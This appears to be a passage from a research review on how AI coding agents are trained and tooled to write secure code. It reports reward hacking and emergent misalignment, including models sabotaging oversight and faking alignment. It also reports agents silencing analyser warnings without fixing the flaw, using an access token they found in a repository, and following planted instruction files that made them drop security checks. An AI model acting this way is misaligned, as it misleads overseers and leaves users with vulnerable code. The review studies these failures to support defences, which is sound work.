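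Wang and colleagues found something similar when they compared Qwen 3.5 35B with the more secure GPT-5.6 Sol on SusVibes tasks that both had completed. Qwen was less than half as likely to plan and test for the relevant security risk, and it tended to stop once the functional tests passed. GPT-5.6 Sol's secure solutions also involved more relevant planning and testing than its insecure ones. A reward for passing tests could teach a model to stop at that point, because further work doesn't increase the reward. But the two models differ in size, data and much else, and Fu's account rests on personal observation, so neither source can show that the reward was responsible.

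The evidence that test-passing rewards *strengthen* insecure habits is moderate for small models and weak for current agents. Yao and colleagues showed that this can happen, and the effect on SafeSQL was too large and consistent to dismiss. The reward hacking studies make it more plausible that large models learn to focus on whatever their graders check, but those studies don't measure vulnerabilities.

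AI companies have greatly expanded reinforcement learning, while the share of working code that is vulnerable has fallen on CWEval and SusVibes. This suggests that rewards for passing tests are not making current agents' code much less secure, since that share would probably have risen if they were. However, the companies may also have trained their models on secure code, which could hide a harmful effect of those rewards.

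### Whether the habit spreads

Training on insecure code can also change how a model behaves in conversations unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues (2025) discovered this by fine-tuning models on programming answers that contained vulnerabilities. According to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models then wrote insecure code and gave toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment because nobody had trained the models to give the harmful answers. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

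Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code, and on insecure code presented as educational material. Neither caused the wider change. The result with educational material suggests that vulnerable code alone isn't enough to cause it. A model that learns to slip vulnerabilities into ordinary answers may be learning to act against the user, who does want the vulnerable code when it's for a lesson.

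This experiment trained models to copy prepared answers that were insecure by design, rather than rewarding them for passing tests. In reinforcement learning, a model writes a mixture of secure and insecure code and gets rewarded for what works. The experiment therefore shows what can happen once a model has learned to write insecure code in a certain context, but not that functional tests teach it to do so.

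Studies of reward hacking come closer to ordinary training. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Anthropic studied what happens when a model learns to hack its rewards in the kind of training the company uses for its products. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite it and another study for the finding that rewards that can be gamed can lead models to sabotage code and human oversight, use tools deceptively, and pretend to be aligned with their developers' aims.

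Similarly, *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that misalignment rose around the time that models learned to hack their rewards, and didn't rise in training runs where they never learned to. The comparison isn't randomised, because the researchers didn't choose which runs would discover a hack, but the timing supports the idea that learning to hack contributed to the rise in misalignment.

Researchers greatly reduced the effect by telling the model during training that the hack was acceptable in that setting, a method called inoculation prompting. Models that learned to hack under such instructions behaved about as well elsewhere as models that never hacked. As with the educational code, the same actions led to less misbehavior in other settings when the model had learned them as something permitted.

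How the model gets that message matters. *Shallow Beliefs* also describes models that learned from invented documents that hacking is compatible with good behavior. After this training, they expressed the belief much more often, even when someone argued against it, but they still became misaligned after learning to hack. A model that behaves well in an evaluation may also still be misaligned. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common remedies can hide the problem so that it appears only in certain contexts.

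The evidence that a habit spreads is therefore fairly good for reward hacking and for vulnerabilities that a model learns to give users without telling them, but weak for ordinary neglect, such as a missing length check in code that otherwise works. An agent that omits the check because nobody mentioned it hasn't deceived anyone or broken a rule, and deception and rule-breaking seem to have made the wider damage worse. To test this, researchers could train one copy of a model on functional tests that reward the insecure method, as happened by accident with SafeSQL, and another on tests that reward both methods equally, then compare how the two behave in conversations that involve no code.

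## Training signals that reward secure code

A reward for passing functional tests can't penalise a vulnerability that those tests miss. The obvious remedy is to score each program for security as well, and to train the model on a weighted average of the two scores:

r = (1 − λ) × r_func + λ × r_sec

Here r_func is the share of functional tests the program passes, r_sec is a security score from 0 to 1, and λ sets how much security counts. If λ is 0.5, a program that passes every functional test gets a reward of 1 when its security score is 1, but 0.5 when the security check finds a vulnerability.

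The reward must cover both function and security because an empty program has no vulnerabilities. When Yao and colleagues rewarded a model for code quality alone, it learned to write empty programs and programs made only of comments. On SecCodePLT+, 28.7% of their largest model's programs worked and had no detected vulnerability, whether they trained it on functional tests alone or on security alone. Training on both raised this to 61.6%.

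The security reward, r_sec, is harder to compute than the functional reward, because running functional tests is routine. Researchers have computed r_sec using static analysers, other language models and real attacks. The choice of method matters because training can magnify even a rare scoring mistake.

### Imitating secure code

Researchers mostly tried to teach models security with examples before they began rewarding it. He and Vechev's SVEN (2023) leaves the model unchanged and learns a prefix, a set of numbers placed before the prompt that steers the model towards secure code. SafeCoder fine-tunes the model on 465 security examples covering 23 types of weakness, along with ordinary instructions. ProSec uses pairs of vulnerable and fixed programs to train the model to prefer the fixed ones.

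Later tests showed that some of the apparent improvement came from code that no longer worked. *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation* (2024) compared SVEN with its original model on 33 prompts. On 11 of them, SVEN scored at least as high as the original model on security alone, but less often wrote code that was both correct and secure. On one prompt that risked cross-site scripting, SVEN's security score was 100% and the original model's was 22.8%, but only 4% of SVEN's programs were both correct and secure, compared with 18% of the original model's.

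Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues found the same problem in *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (2026), an audit of SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec, a method that rewrites prompts. Between 37% and 60% of the programs that counted as secure didn't work. The researchers also altered the prompts, for example by rephrasing a comment as a beginner's question or by changing "validate inputs" to its opposite. Only 3% to 17% of the resulting programs were both functional and secure.

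Those last figures are low partly because the audit was strict. A program counted only if it passed the static analysers, GPT-4o's review and the tests, so a single false alarm was enough to reject it. A comment telling the model to disable validation is also an instruction to write insecure code, and many models would follow it.

### Following data through a program

In REAL, the security score comes from Yao and colleagues' own static analyser. For most weaknesses, it looks for a path from a source, such as text that a user typed, to a sink, such as the function that runs a database command. Suppose a hotel's website searches for rooms like this:

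```python
query = "SELECT * FROM rooms WHERE price < " + max_price
cursor.execute(query)
```

The analyser follows the user's text from `max_price` into `query`, and from there into `execute`. Nothing on the way makes the text safe, so r_sec is 0. If the program sends the price separately through a placeholder, the analyser accepts it and r_sec is 1. A program that doesn't run gets a total reward of −1.

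A variable's value can change as a program runs, which makes it harder to track. The analyser therefore first rewrites the program so that each variable receives a value only once. If the program later assigned a harmless query to `query`, the rewritten version would store it under a new name, and the analyser could tell the two queries apart.

Yao and colleagues saved examples of how their smallest model's answers to one hotel-room task changed during training. At first, the model pasted the user's text into the query and also wrote AND where the task called for OR. It learned to use placeholders before it corrected the logic. Security was apparently easier to learn because placeholders work the same way in every database task, while the logic differs from task to task.

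On SecCodePLT+, the share of the largest model's programs that both worked and had no detected vulnerabilities rose from 11.0% to 61.6%. Among its working programs, the share with detected vulnerabilities fell from 63% (31 of 49) to 19% (23 of 124). Some of the rise to 61.6% probably came from practice on this kind of task rather than from the reward, because fine-tuning the same model on the dataset's own secure solutions instead brought the share of working, secure programs to 46.3%.

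The main weakness of these results is that the same analyser supplied both the reward and the final score. The model's score would have improved whether it had learned to write secure code or vulnerable code that the analyser couldn't detect. This also undermines the researchers' finding that their analyser was a better reward than security tests, because the analyser scored that comparison too.

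### Using another model as the judge

Wu and colleagues, who developed SecCoderX, argue that static analysers are too slow for this kind of training and cover too few types of weakness. Their security score comes from a language model with 8 billion parameters, which reasons about a program and decides whether it contains a particular weakness. They wrote each of their 24,000 training tasks around one weakness, which is the one the model checks for.

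The judge makes many mistakes. On four collections of labelled code, it caught an average of 81% of the vulnerable samples, but only 59% of the samples it flagged were vulnerable. If half of the samples were secure, it must have wrongly flagged more than half of the secure ones. These collections are difficult, and GPT-4.1 did slightly worse overall. Random mistakes do limited harm because they tend to cancel out over thousands of attempts. But if the judge always misses the same kind of vulnerability, more training won't correct the error.

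The full reward combines the judge's verdict with SecCoderX's comparison between the new program and the one the model wrote before training:

r = r_fmt + r_vul + r_len + r_vul × r_len × (1 + r_ast)

- r_fmt is 1 if the answer has the right format, and 0 otherwise.
- r_vul is 2 if the judge finds no vulnerability, and 0 otherwise.
- r_len is 1 if the program is between 30% shorter and 50% longer than the old one. It is −0.5 if the program is 30% to 50% shorter, and −2 for anything outside those limits.
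- r_ast measures how similar the two programs' structures are, from 0 to 1.

The formula gives these rewards to some typical programs, if all of them have the right format:

| Program | r_vul | r_len | r_ast | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged secure, similar to the old program | 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 7.6 |
| Judged vulnerable, similar to the old program | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 2 |
| Empty | 2 | −2 | 0 | −3 |
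| Judged secure, twice as long | 2 | −2 | 0.5 | −5 |
| Judged vulnerable, twice as long | 0 | −2 | 0.5 | −1 |

The formula solves the problem of empty programs by rewarding them less than vulnerable ones. But it also penalises a secure program that needs much more code, and even rewards it less than a vulnerable program of the same length. Wu and colleagues chose these limits because most security fixes add only a little code. Adding a missing length check does take little code, but moving a payment key from the source code to a secrets manager takes more.

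The table below gives their results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, averaged over two benchmarks. The last column is the average functional score when every insecure program counts as zero.

| Method | Secure programs | Functional score | Functional score, secure programs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 47.6% | 57.3% | 32.5% |
| SafeCoder | 43.7% | 40.4% | 20.2% |
| ProSec | 48.3% | 37.2% | 20.5% |
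| SecCoderX | 54.0% | 56.3% | 35.8% |

SecCoderX kept almost all of the original model's functionality, while SafeCoder and ProSec lost a lot of it. But SecCoderX's gain in the last column is only about 3 points, and most of that comes from a benchmark where Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether the code did what the prompt asked. On CWEval, which runs functional tests, the gain was 1.4 points, equivalent to fewer than two of its 119 tasks.

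The evidence that ProSec reduces functionality is mixed. In *PurpCode*, Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025) applied both older methods, SafeCoder and ProSec, to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. SafeCoder again did serious damage, cutting the share of ordinary programming problems the model solved on HumanEval+ from 79.9% to 48.8%, while ProSec raised it slightly, to 82.3%. ProSec's lead author helped Liu and colleagues set up the comparison, which may have made a difference. But Wu and colleagues found that ProSec reduced functionality on their security benchmarks in all three models they tested, so one poor set-up may not explain the disagreement.

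### Rewarding individual tokens

A single score for a whole program doesn't show which part earned it. In the smart-card example, the secure and insecure versions differed by one length check. If the secure version gets a higher reward, training reinforces all of its tokens (the small pieces of text that a language model writes one at a time), including those unrelated to security. Training therefore needs many attempts to separate the effect of the check from everything else in the program.

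*Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (Quan, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces SRCode, which gives some tokens their own reward. A stronger teacher model reads the finished program and marks the tokens that implement a protection, and each marked token earns a fixed bonus. If a 200-token function contains a ten-token length check, only those ten tokens get the bonus. When the teacher finds a vulnerability, every token in the program shares the penalty equally, because a missing check has no tokens of its own to penalise.

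Before this stage, the researchers fine-tuned the model to find and repair vulnerabilities. The table gives the results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on CWEval's 52 C and C++ tasks:

| Training | Functional and secure | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 15 |
| Fine-tuning | 32.7% | 17 |
| Fine-tuning, then rewards for whole programs | 30.8% | 16 |
| Fine-tuning, then rewards that include single tokens | 38.5% | 20 |

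With token rewards, the model solved four more tasks, which is weak evidence on its own. It also improved on two other security benchmarks, though those check only whether code is secure, not whether it works.

A bonus for protective code could also encourage unnecessary protection, such as checking the same length three times or adding a check that can never fail. The bonus depends entirely on the teacher's opinion, and Quan and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the quality of the training.

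### Teaching the rules before rewarding them

PurpCode starts by teaching the model to recall security rules. Liu and colleagues gave a model programming requests together with the relevant rules, such as a warning to use `yaml.safe_load` rather than `yaml.load` when reading a YAML file. The model wrote its reasoning and then its answer, and the researchers kept only the answers that passed their checks. They then fine-tuned the model on these examples, leaving out the rules supplied with each request, so that it would learn to recall the right rule itself. This habit might have helped Kimi-K3 on the YAML import task.

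In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, Amazon's static analyser CodeGuru provides the security score for requests that could lead to insecure code. Other requests test whether the model writes correct programs, answers harmless questions and refuses to help with attacks.

This model also learned to write no code, since an answer without code is always secure. Liu and colleagues responded by giving the full reward of 1 only to answers that contain secure code. Vulnerable code gets 0, while a refusal still gets 0.8 because the model should refuse some malicious requests.

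The 0.8 reward for refusing gives the model a new reason to refuse. If it writes secure code for a certain request 60% of the time, it earns an average of 0.6 by trying, so it does better by refusing until it can succeed more than 80% of the time. The training also included ordinary programming tasks, where a refusal earns nothing, and this seems to have prevented excessive refusals. On 589 harmless requests that mention security topics, the 14-billion-parameter model's rate of answering with secure code rose from 83.9% to 97.3%.

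| Benchmark | Before training | After learning rules | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLMSec, secure programs | 39.6% | 54.7% | 98.4% |
| CyberSecEval, secure programs | 64.9% | 68.2% | 76.6% |
| CWEval in Python, functional and secure programs | 48.0% | 52.0% | 52.0% |

The gains look large in the first two rows, where static analysers decided which programs were secure. In the last row, where the programs also had to work, the gain is one task out of 25. One likely reason is that the training used separate requests for security and for functional correctness, so the model could earn the full security reward for a program that didn't work.

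### When training finds the detector's blind spot

Every security score described so far comes from a program or model that reads source code, and each will miss some vulnerabilities. Suppose that secure programs pass the functional tests 80% of the time and insecure ones 90% of the time. With λ at 0.5, the average rewards are:

| Program | r_func | r_sec | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure | 0.8 | 1 | 0.90 |
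| Insecure, detected | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Insecure, undetected | 0.9 | 1 | 0.95 |

Secure code earns twice as much as insecure code that the detector catches, but slightly less than insecure code that it misses. Undetected insecure code earns (1 − λ) × 0.1 more than secure code, where λ is the weight given to security. Raising λ shrinks this difference, but it reaches zero only when functional tests no longer count.

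The undetected kind can be very rare at first and still take over. Suppose that 30% of a model's programs are secure, 69% are insecure in a way that the detector catches, and 1% are insecure in a way that it misses. If each update multiplies the probability of each kind by exp(reward), as in the earlier two-solution model, training goes like this:

| Updates | Average reward | Secure | Insecure, undetected | Functional and secure |
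|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.59 | 30% | 1% | 24% |
| 20 | 0.90 | 92% | 8% | 73% |
| 60 | 0.92 | 60% | 40% | 48% |
| 100 | 0.94 | 17% | 83% | 13% |

The reward works well for the first 20 updates. After that, the average reward keeps rising while the model's code gets worse, and by the end the code is less secure than it was before training. This is overoptimisation, in which training keeps raising a proxy score while the quality it is meant to measure stalls or falls.

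The decline depends on insecure code passing the functional tests more often than secure code. If both kinds passed equally often, they would earn the same reward, and undetected insecure code would settle at about 3% of the total. A team could also stop training after 20 updates, but it would need a separate, more accurate measure of security to know when to stop.

### Attacking the program instead of reading it

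Le and colleagues developed FALCON to make the security score harder to game. One language model, the attacker, writes probes, which are small scripts that call the new code with hostile inputs. FALCON runs each probe in a sandbox (an isolated environment) and records a trace of what the program returned, the files and commands it used, and any errors. A separate verifier then checks the trace for harm.

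To test for path traversal, for instance, a probe can put a file containing a unique marker outside the program's permitted folder, then request a file whose name contains "../". If the marker appears in the output, the attack worked, regardless of how the code is written.

The verifier first checks whether the program crashed, then applies 21 fixed rules that cover 33 entries in the CWE catalogue. When FALCON repairs code, a language model judges any trace that the rules can't settle. Judging a trace is easier than judging source code, because a trace records one run, while the code could run in many ways. Given test inputs with known answers, GPT-5.2 judged 88% of the traces correctly but only 61% of the programs. These inputs came from CWEval, so the figures don't measure whether FALCON's own attacker would have found them.

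A probe can also produce false evidence. It might replace the function it is supposed to attack with its own version, or open the secret file itself and then report a leak. FALCON's faithfulness check first rejects any probe that redefines its target or performs the sensitive operation itself. FALCON then runs the remaining probes and checks the recorded calls to confirm that the target caused the reported behavior. On SusVibes, the faithfulness check rejected 11.4% of 24,515 probes, mostly after they had run.

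Le and colleagues compared FALCON with other rewards, including SecCodePRM, a language model that scores code for security. They trained two Qwen models on SecCodePLT+ with λ set to 0.5, then graded the trained models on 164 other tasks using the dataset's own functional and security tests. None of the rewards used the tests for those 164 tasks.

| Source of the security score | Functional and secure, 3 billion parameters | Functional and secure, 7 billion parameters |
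|---|---|---|
| REAL | 38.8% | 57.1% |
| SecCodePRM | 29.5% | 54.5% |
| REAL and SecCodePRM | 38.0% | 56.9% |
| FALCON | 49.3% | 68.7% |
| FALCON and REAL | 57.3% | 70.9% |
| FALCON and SecCodePRM | 52.0% | 77.3% |

All six rewards rose during training, but when the smaller model trained on REAL or SecCodePRM alone, its test results eventually fell while its reward kept rising, as in the blind-spot calculation. Yao and colleagues had reported 60.4% for a REAL model of the same size, using their own analyser to judge security. The two training runs differed in other ways, but a gap of more than 20 points suggests that the small model had partly learned to satisfy the analyser. The larger model's scores were much closer, at 61.6% and 57.1%.

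Averaging two security scores should help if the detectors miss different flaws. In the calculation above, an insecure program that gets past only one of two detectors has a security score of 0.5 and an average reward of 0.70, well below the 0.90 for secure code. Only insecure programs that get past both detectors receive a higher reward than secure code. Adding SecCodePRM to REAL didn't help, perhaps because both analyze source code and miss some of the same flaws. Adding FALCON to either one helped a great deal.

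FALCON can also miss vulnerabilities. During reinforcement learning, it gives a program the full security score unless a probe triggers one of its fixed rules, so it doesn't penalise vulnerabilities that the probes fail to expose. Le and colleagues chose this approach to avoid penalising correct code by mistake. To save time, they also wrote the probes once and reused them throughout training. They acknowledge that a model could learn to write code that withstands those probes but not other attacks.

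### Overoptimisation during repair

The same problem can occur without training, when an agent keeps revising a program until a security check approves it. Le and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini up to five rounds to improve its CWEval solutions, with four sources of feedback. They hid the benchmark's own tests and used them only to measure results.

| Source of feedback | Change in the share it judged secure | Change in the functional-and-secure rate |
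|---|---|---|
| FALCON | +33.3 points | +25.2 points |
| The static analyser CodeQL | +5.0 points | +6.7 points |
| A model that reads the code | +16.0 points | No change |
| A model that writes attacks and their expected results | +11.8 points | −1.7 points |

With FALCON, the functional-and-secure rate rose from 61.3% to 86.6%. The model that read the code approved many more programs by the end, although the programs were no better overall. FALCON's attacker doesn't predict results, because if a model predicts the wrong output for a correct program, the agent may break the program to match that prediction.

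The gains were much smaller on SusVibes, where agents work in real projects. Le and colleagues tested four models in three agent frameworks, and FALCON raised the average functional-and-secure rate by 3 to 5 percentage points. For GPT-5.4, it rose from 20.3% to 25.3%, and the functional pass rate also rose slightly. About 64% of the model's working solutions were still vulnerable, down from 71%.

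The gain may be smaller partly because the attacker gets the public request and the new code but not the security tests, so it has to guess what could go wrong. In the SusVibes task about login cookies, a probe would expose the flaw only if it checked whether old sessions still worked. The attacker was also the same model that had written the code, so it may have overlooked the same things. More probes help. On CWEval, GPT-5.4 found apparent violations in 20% of its own programs with one probe each, and in 40% with ten to twenty.

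### Training agents on whole projects

Most of these training experiments used models of 3 to 14 billion parameters and tasks that need a single short program. Wang and colleagues came closer to the way people use coding agents. They trained Qwen 3.5 35B to work through whole tasks with tools, and hidden functional and security tests decided the reward:

| Result of the attempt | Reward |
|---|---|
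| No patch | −1 |
| A patch that can't be applied | −0.75 |
| A patch that fails both sets of tests | −0.5 |
| Passes only the functional tests | 0.5 |
| Passes both sets of tests | 1 |

The training method compares each attempt with the average of eight attempts at the same task, and reinforces those above the average. This can reinforce insecure code even though secure code receives twice the reward. If four attempts work but are insecure and the other four fail both sets of tests, the average reward is zero, so training reinforces the four insecure attempts. Replacing one of the failures with a secure attempt raises the average to only about 0.19, and the insecure attempts are still above it.

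Secure attempts therefore have to be fairly common before the reward discourages insecure ones. They made up about 30% of attempts when the agent built web back ends from scratch, but only 15% when it added features to existing projects. The results differed in the same way:

| Type of task | Training | Passed functional tests | Passed both | Working solutions that were vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
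| New web back ends | None | 33.7% | 18.5% | 45% |
| New web back ends | Fine-tuning and rewards | 51.0% | 33.9% | 33% |
| Existing projects | None | 58.3% | 13.3% | 77% |
| Existing projects | Fine-tuning and rewards | 60.7% | 14.0% | 77% |

Most of the improvement on back ends came from fine-tuning, which taught the agent to plan for security risks and write both secure code and security tests. Fine-tuning alone reached 32.2% on the combined measure. A similar amount of training on programming examples without planning or testing reached 24.1%. This fits the earlier observation that the untrained Qwen agent tended to stop once its functional tests passed.

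The training also helped with some types of weakness that it hadn't covered. On 78 SusVibes tasks involving such weaknesses, the number of solutions that passed both sets of tests rose from about 6 to 12 with rewards, or to 15 with the researchers' hint-based method instead. The vulnerable share of the agent's working solutions fell less, from about 63% to 54% with rewards and 50% with hints, because the agent also completed many more of these tasks.

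These results suggest that security rewards can work for agents, but mainly on tasks where the agent already succeeds fairly often. The rewards also require security tests. An attack written for SQL injection can be reused on thousands of programs, but testing whether a password belongs in a published report requires a decision about that particular program. Leading agents almost always failed the LSCBench tasks that depend on such decisions, and explicitly asking for security barely helped.

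All of these experiments used open models with at most 35 billion parameters, so they don't show whether the companies behind the leading agents reward security in training, or how well it would work if they did. A stronger model might benefit more, because it would write secure code often enough for the reward to reinforce it. But it might also be better at finding ways to write insecure code that the detector misses.

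## Tools that catch or prevent insecure shortcuts

Most teams can't retrain the coding agents they use, but they can choose which tools to use with them. Some tools make secure code easier to write. Others add a check that the code has to pass, and an agent can pass it by fixing the problem or sometimes by hiding it.

Suppose the shop now asks its agent for a page that refunds card payments. The agent writes this code, and the integration test passes:

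```python
stripe.api_key = "sk_live_..."
database_password = "autumn-invoices"

@app.post("/refund/<payment_id>")
def refund(payment_id):
    stripe.Refund.create(payment_intent=payment_id)
    return "Refunded"
```

The live payment key and the database password are both in the source code. The page also never checks who is asking, so anyone who has its address and a payment number can order a refund. Different tools can deal with these problems at different points before the code joins the shared repository:

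| Point | Tool | Payment key | Database password | Missing access check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first edit | Standing instructions | May prevent it | May prevent it | May prevent it, if a rule covers refunds |
| While writing | Library or framework with secure defaults | Little effect | Little effect | Can prevent it |
| While writing | Static analyser | Often catches it | Sometimes catches it | Rarely catches it |
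| While running the code | Credential broker | Leaves no key to copy | Helps only if it handles database logins | No effect |
| Commit and push | Secret scanner | Catches the known format | Often misses it | Always misses it |
| Before merging | Second model | May catch it, but after the push | May catch it, but after the push | May catch it |

### Instructions in the repository

Many repositories contain a file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that the agent loads at the start of every session. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied 2,303 of these files and found that 75.9% covered test procedures but only 14.8% covered security.

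How much security instructions help depends on how specific they are. Guo, Patir and colleagues (2026), in *PRECEPT*, ran Codex, Claude Code and Qwen Code on the same model, Qwen3.6, with short Python tasks that each risked one type of weakness. They varied the guidance in the prompt:

| Guidance | Runs that produced working but vulnerable code |
|---|---|
| None | 27.5% |
| One-line reminder | 25.3% |
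| All 218 secure coding principles from OWASP, a security non-profit | 24.2% |
| Only the relevant principles | 23.3% |
| The relevant principle, rewritten for that kind of code | 16.7% |
| Guidance written for that exact task | 6.9% |

Only the last two rows differ from the first by more than chance could easily explain. The reminder had a much smaller effect here than it had for GPT-5.6-Sol on LSCBench, though its effect varied between models there too. Therefore, for the shop, a rule such as "every page that moves money must check that the user is an administrator" should work better than "restrict access to authorised users".

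The agents fixed 85.7% of their vulnerabilities after seeing the failed security tests, but none saved the lesson for later sessions unless the researchers asked. When the researchers did ask, almost half of the notes referred to functions or data fields specific to the task. These notes helped with variants of the same task, but didn't measurably help with other tasks that risked the same weakness.

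Guo and colleagues then built a system that rewrites the published principles after an agent's failures. It keeps a new version only if the code from fresh runs is more secure and loses little functionality. On new groups of tasks, the share of working code that was secure rose from about 80% to at least 97%. But the system needs security tests to learn from, and these tasks were much smaller than a real project.

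A badly chosen rule can break working code. Dhuri (*Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, 2026) tested a 278-word rules file with four agents on small web applications, some of which handled payments. One rule called for idempotency keys, which are labels that stop a repeated request from charging a customer twice. Another called for the agent to do exactly what the task specified, and the tasks didn't mention idempotency keys. Codex CLI followed the first rule, and its score on hidden functional tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. The other agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points.

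Dhuri's experiment couldn't show whether the file prevented vulnerabilities, because the agents wrote none of the kinds the experiment checked for, even without the file. All 31 warnings from the checkers were false alarms.

Instructions to write *insecure* code also had no consistent effect in a small test. In *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller (2026) planted memory files that described defensive checks as bad engineering. Across 36 C and C++ tasks, the change in the share of secure solutions ranged from −8 to +6 percentage points, which is within the range of chance. But in one case, Claude Code reported that it had left out checks because of instructions in CLAUDE.md, and the code was vulnerable. Teams should review changes to these files as carefully as changes to code.

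Agents may also follow instruction files less closely as a session goes on, according to a finding cited in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026).

### Secure defaults and safer examples

A secure default works even when the agent forgets a rule. For example, the Python library for login tokens requires code to name a signing algorithm.

The shop could also use a framework that requires an administrator's login for every page unless the programmer marks the page as public. The refund page would then block strangers even though the agent left out the check. The integration test might also fail, and the agent might mark the page as public to make it pass. But doing so would add a line to the code, which is easier for a reviewer to notice than a missing check.

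Simpler libraries can also be too limited. Fischer, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Stack Overflow Considered Helpful!*, note that developers in an earlier experiment produced fewer working solutions with simplified encryption libraries. Some libraries didn't cover what developers needed, so developers went back to Stack Overflow for examples.

Fischer and colleagues therefore tried to steer people towards better examples on the site, where 99.4% of the insecure examples had a secure counterpart for the same purpose. They trained a classifier to recognise insecure encryption code and added warnings to the snippets it flagged. Beside each warning, they listed similar snippets with no known problem. If someone copied an insecure snippet anyway, the rest of the page blurred as a reminder.

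The researchers gave 27 participants, most of them students, an hour to complete five tasks. They randomly assigned 16 to the altered site and 11 to a version without these features.

| Task | Secure solutions with the features | Secure solutions without them |
|---|---|---|
| Create an encryption key | 84.6% | 40.0% |
| Accept only one server's certificate | 76.9% | 33.3% |
| Choose a cipher and its settings | 86.7% | 81.8% |

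The features had no detectable effect on whether the code worked. Even with the features, fewer than half of the solutions were secure on the other two tasks, which were creating an initialisation vector and choosing a version of the secure connection protocol.

Warnings alone weren't enough to keep people from using insecure code. Both groups copied insecure snippets in about the same proportion to secure ones, but the group with warnings and reminders tended to discard the insecure ones before pasting. The researchers attribute most of this difference to the reminder. People rarely clicked on the recommended alternatives, which accounted for about a tenth of their visits to secure posts.

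The classifier's mistakes also led four participants to write insecure initialisation vectors, using snippets that the site had wrongly recommended. A tool that offers an agent "approved" code could spread mistakes in the same way.

### Letting the agent use a key without reading it

A credential broker is a program that holds a key and makes authenticated requests on the agent's behalf. The key never enters the agent's environment, so the agent can't paste it into the source code.

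*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* describes a design in which the owner stores an API key in a vault and links it to one service's address. The agent's code can use this connection but receives only its name. A trusted program outside the agent's environment adds the key to the code's requests, but only to those sent to that address.

Researchers at Corvic AI, which developed this vault, tested it with 16 probes in September 2026, and all gave the expected result. An authenticated request to GitHub succeeded, but the researchers found no key in the agent's environment variables, request headers or common credential files, or in replies from three outside services that repeat back whatever they receive. This was a small test by the vendor, and it didn't cover attacks such as redirecting a request to another address.

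One connection failed because the vault put the key in a request header, but the service expected it in the web address. Nothing leaked, but an agent blocked this way might look for another key. In one of Dhuri's tests, where the supplied credential had expired, OpenCode used an access token it found in the repository in all five runs without the rules file. With the file, no such token reached the service in five runs, although a filter had to block one attempt with an administrator's token.

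A broker also doesn't limit what the key can do. If the shop's key can refund any payment, an agent can order a wrong refund without seeing the key. The shop should use a key with fewer powers or add a filter that blocks forbidden requests. Dhuri put such a filter between agents and a practice service. The agents attempted a forbidden request in only 5 of 90 steps, and the filter blocked every attempt.

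A program can leak a key by printing it, even when the key isn't in the source code. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, examined 17,022 skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that extend what an agent can do. They found 520 that leaked credentials, 83 of them deliberately malicious. Debug messages caused 73.5% of the accidental leaks. A programmer might print a login token while testing a script and forget to remove the line. The agent's software then copies the script's output into the text the model reads, and a later request can retrieve the token.

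A broker prevents this kind of leak for the keys it holds, but only in code that runs behind it. The shop's finished website also has to reach Stripe, so the shop needs either a broker or a secrets manager on its own server.

### Static analysers during the task

An analyser can warn the agent while it is still writing, when mistakes are easy to correct. Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, ran the analyser Semgrep after each line a model wrote. When Semgrep raised a warning, their software deleted the flagged line and everything after it, added the warning and a recommended fix to the prompt, and let the model continue.

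On RiskyPy, a set of tasks whose typical solutions trigger such warnings, this raised the share of DeepSeek-V4.1-flash's programs that were both functional and secure from 52.5% to 64.4%. It also lowered the share that worked, whether secure or not, from 96.3% to 82.2%. A language model judged both functionality and security. Two older Qwen models didn't benefit.

On a more varied set of tasks, Semgrep and a second analyser, Bandit, flagged only 4.2% to 5.6% of the programs that worked but failed a security test. These tools look for suspicious code, but code that is missing a check often looks normal, like the call to Stripe on the refund page.

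The analysers also raised many false alarms. On RiskyPy, between 39% and 52% of the working programs they flagged were secure. Developers ignore tools that raise frequent false alarms. *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* (2026) reports that developers want fewer than 15% to 20% of warnings to be false, but that more than 76% can be irrelevant in practice.

Models often make the opposite mistake and follow a warning they should ignore. One set of tasks required a web server to accept connections from outside its container, which Semgrep flags as risky. Although the prompt included an instruction to ignore any recommendation that conflicted with the task, the models removed the required setting in 79 of 83 cases. Lunghi and colleagues therefore recommend filtering out conflicting warnings before the model reads them.

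An agent can also remove a warning without removing the vulnerability. On RiskyPy, this happened in 8.6% to 12.1% of cases, although some of those programs may have had a second, unrelated weakness. Four analyser-guided methods, each tested on three models, produced significantly more working programs without warnings in all 12 comparisons, but security improved significantly in only 2 of them according to the separate judge.

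The quickest way to silence a warning is to make the analyser ignore it. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) explains that in SonarQube, a static analyser, the comment `//NOSONAR` hides every warning on a line, and an annotation can hide one type of warning throughout a class, including in code added later. These features are useful when the analyser raises a false alarm, but an agent whose task is to produce a clean report could also use them to hide a real vulnerability. A team can guard against this by requiring a person to approve each new suppression.

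Warnings helped most when the fix was a simple replacement. With DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, advice to use a safer XML parser solved the problem in 30 of 99 cases and broke the program in 2. Advice to stop passing commands through the shell, which often requires restructuring the code, solved the problem in 4 of 45 cases and broke the program in 5. A check that attacks the running program, as FALCON's does, is harder to pass with a cosmetic change.

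### Scanning commits and pushes for secrets

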